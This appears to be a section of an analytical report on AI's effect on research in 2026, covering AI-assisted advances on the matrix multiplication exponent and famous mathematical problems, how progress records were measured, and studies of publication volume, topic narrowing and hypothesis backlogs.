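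Until the autumn of 2026, work on the matrix multiplication exponent seemed to have nearly reached its limit. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent by a total of 0.0024. Days after METR's survey, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it by another 0.00016 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, 2026). They rewrote the calculation to handle 7 million adjustable numbers instead of about 25,000, then used AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to improve their optimisation program. AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of the gain. Like every improvement of the past 40 years, theirs relied on a technique called the laser method.

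OpenAI's model took a different approach, starting from the multiplication of polynomials. It lowered the exponent to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six improvements combined. People have since checked and extended the result. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that holds for every number system in which division works. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Rafael Pass found an independent proof. On 6 October, the day OpenAI made its results public, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) presented another refinement of the laser method, which improved on Dupont and colleagues' result by 0.000018.

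In November, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 2.25 is the exact answer, along with a version that a computer can check. Many researchers had expected 2. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was less surprised by the value than by AI's ability to prove any limit above 2, because he had not expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

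A logistic curve fitted to the exponent in 2024 would probably have put the limit just below 2.371. That was close to the limit of one technique, but the problem itself allowed a lower exponent. Computer scientists had known since 2015 that a broad family of similar techniques could not get below about 2.308, but nobody had found a better technique. The long stall was therefore poor evidence that the field had run out of ideas. The new progress may also have been brief, because the November proof implies that the exponent had already reached its lowest possible value on 2 October.

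None of this makes AI cheaper to train. As Maier points out, the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get ever larger, and the result would not change practical computing.

### Old problems in mathematics

In August, METR looked at five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped to settle in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which turned out to be false in three or more dimensions. METR considered this weak evidence of acceleration because few problems on the lists are solved in any period. On the most active list, Ben Green's 100 open problems, just under two were solved per year between 2019 and 2025.

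By August, only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, announced in 2000, had been solved. Two more were solved within the next few months. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November.

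The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. After decades of work, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of these zeros. Anthropic reported in August that a research version of Claude had raised that to 67.2%. OpenAI's model then proved that no zero can lie more than a fixed distance from the line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver of the region around it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis in a more general form, with 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

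These problems are famous, so they may not be typical. OpenAI's October release covers a wider range, with 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI reported solving 63% of these open problems completely and special cases of another 27%. It provided complete computer-checked proofs for 42% of the results, and withdrew three of the proofs within days. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier for a computer to find than a general proof.

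That was a large advance on earlier AI mathematics. In 2025, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The system slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and matched it on 36.

OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems and made progress on about 9% of them, including about 6% that it fully solved. The other 91% may be much harder, or may need ideas that the model cannot find. Running the same model on them again would help show which ones it missed by bad luck.

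### Are old fields restarting?

The solutions suggest that mathematicians already had many useful ideas they had not combined. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's paper on the zeros describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the full Riemann proof draws on nearly all the number theory of the past 50 years, in every branch of the subject. Few people could master so much material, so the burden of knowledge and scarce attention may explain more of the long delay than a lack of ideas does. Automation would largely remove those two obstacles.

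A field has restarted only if one solution leads to more. Early signs of this appear in OpenAI's release, where four other papers cite the result on the zeros, and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results. AI was building on AI results before mathematicians had time to absorb them. This weakens the argument that human attention must set the pace, at least where computers can check the work.

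People still want to understand the results, and that takes longer. Experts had worked through the proof about the zeros by mid-October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But when Alpöge asked Claude to write out the full Riemann proof for human readers, the text came to more than 250,000 pages, and he did not publish it. He expects mathematicians to simplify the proof greatly.

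The amount of human help also varied. Most results in OpenAI's release came from a simple prompt, but Alpöge's expertise played a major part in repeated attempts with Claude. The Riemann proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

AI has advanced some areas of mathematics less. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves with a high "rank", a measure of how rich a curve's fractional solutions are, raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches relied on a technique from 2006, and Quanta Magazine treats the race as an example of AI's current limits. The race resembles the last years of the laser method, when more computation produced better records but no new approach.

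Mathematics is also unusually well suited to automation because it needs no experiments. The autumn's results are strong evidence that a long stall does not imply a lack of ideas, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI research would progress with a limited supply of chips.

### Why some records moved and others did not

METR suggests that security may have accelerated most because people spent the most on it. Anthropic, for example, announced that it would donate up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But mathematics advanced without comparable spending. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, so results on all 372 problems would have cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars, not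 counting failed attempts. Spending was not always enough, either. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek said that people had used a great deal of AI on the small language model competition with little result.

AI may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others, perhaps because developers have trained it more on certain tasks or because the problems suit it better. Easy checking cannot fully explain the difference, because a computer can time a training run or score a chess program as easily as it can check a proof.

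The way METR measured progress probably contributed to the difference. Every new vulnerability or solved problem adds to a count, but a record changes only when AI beats the best result anyone has achieved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on 36 problems, which was an achievement but would not have changed any record. AI could therefore become very useful in a field before the field's records improve, and the records could then improve suddenly, as they did in matrix multiplication.

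Secrecy is a more serious problem for forecasts of AI research. Anthropic, for example, restricted how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help outsiders develop leading language models. Of METR's series, the public training competitions are the closest to AI research, but they may miss much of what AI contributes inside companies. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Secrecy does not explain the steady pace of Stockfish, whose developers publish their code.

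Poor data could also hide an acceleration. Security databases record each reported vulnerability with a date, whereas a mathematical problem may stay on a list of open problems for years after someone solves it. This could explain why mathematics looked less dramatic than security in August. It is a poor explanation for chess and the training competitions, which are measured precisely and often.

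### More papers and a narrower range of topics

Most scientists do not work on problems with a clear solution or a single record to beat, so researchers have studied AI's effect on their work through the papers they publish. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. A language model trained to recognise papers that used AI methods identified about 311,000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

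Scientists who take up AI may already be more productive or better funded. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI, but the comparison cannot rule out every such difference.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that turns each paper into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered a range 4.63% narrower than samples of other papers, and the range was also narrower in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged with each other's work 22% less when that work used AI. The narrowing seems to happen mainly because AI is easiest to apply where scientists have already collected plenty of data.

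The 4.63% figure is the difference between two groups of papers, not a measured fall in the range of science as a whole. Fewer than 1% of papers used AI, so the effect on the total must have been small. Most of the AI papers also used older forms of machine learning, and the study leaves out mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's October results covered most areas of mathematics, but the model worked on problems it was given. Whether AI narrows research may depend partly on who chooses the problems and whether they choose them based on the available data.

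If automated AI research narrowed in the same way, it might exhaust the improvements that are easiest to measure and neglect new approaches. Progress would then level off before the ideas ran out.

### Untested ideas and unread papers

A more recent survey, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain where their work was getting stuck. It was done for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

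A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while science speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to produce 10 hypotheses a month and test 8. If AI raises these numbers to 20 and 12, the laboratory tests 50% more hypotheses, but its backlog grows by 8 a month instead of 2. The survey is therefore consistent with a moderate speed-up, much smaller than the increase in ideas. It relies on scientists' own estimates and does not show whether the extra hypotheses were worth testing.

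The number of papers is rising as well. METR found that monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. In November, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two. The increase came even though the organisers had limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions public under the authors' names.

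In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors must now provide a video of one of them explaining the work. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each has about twice as many papers to judge. The committee also allows reviewers to use AI, which could reduce their workload if AI proves as good at judging papers as it is at helping to write them.
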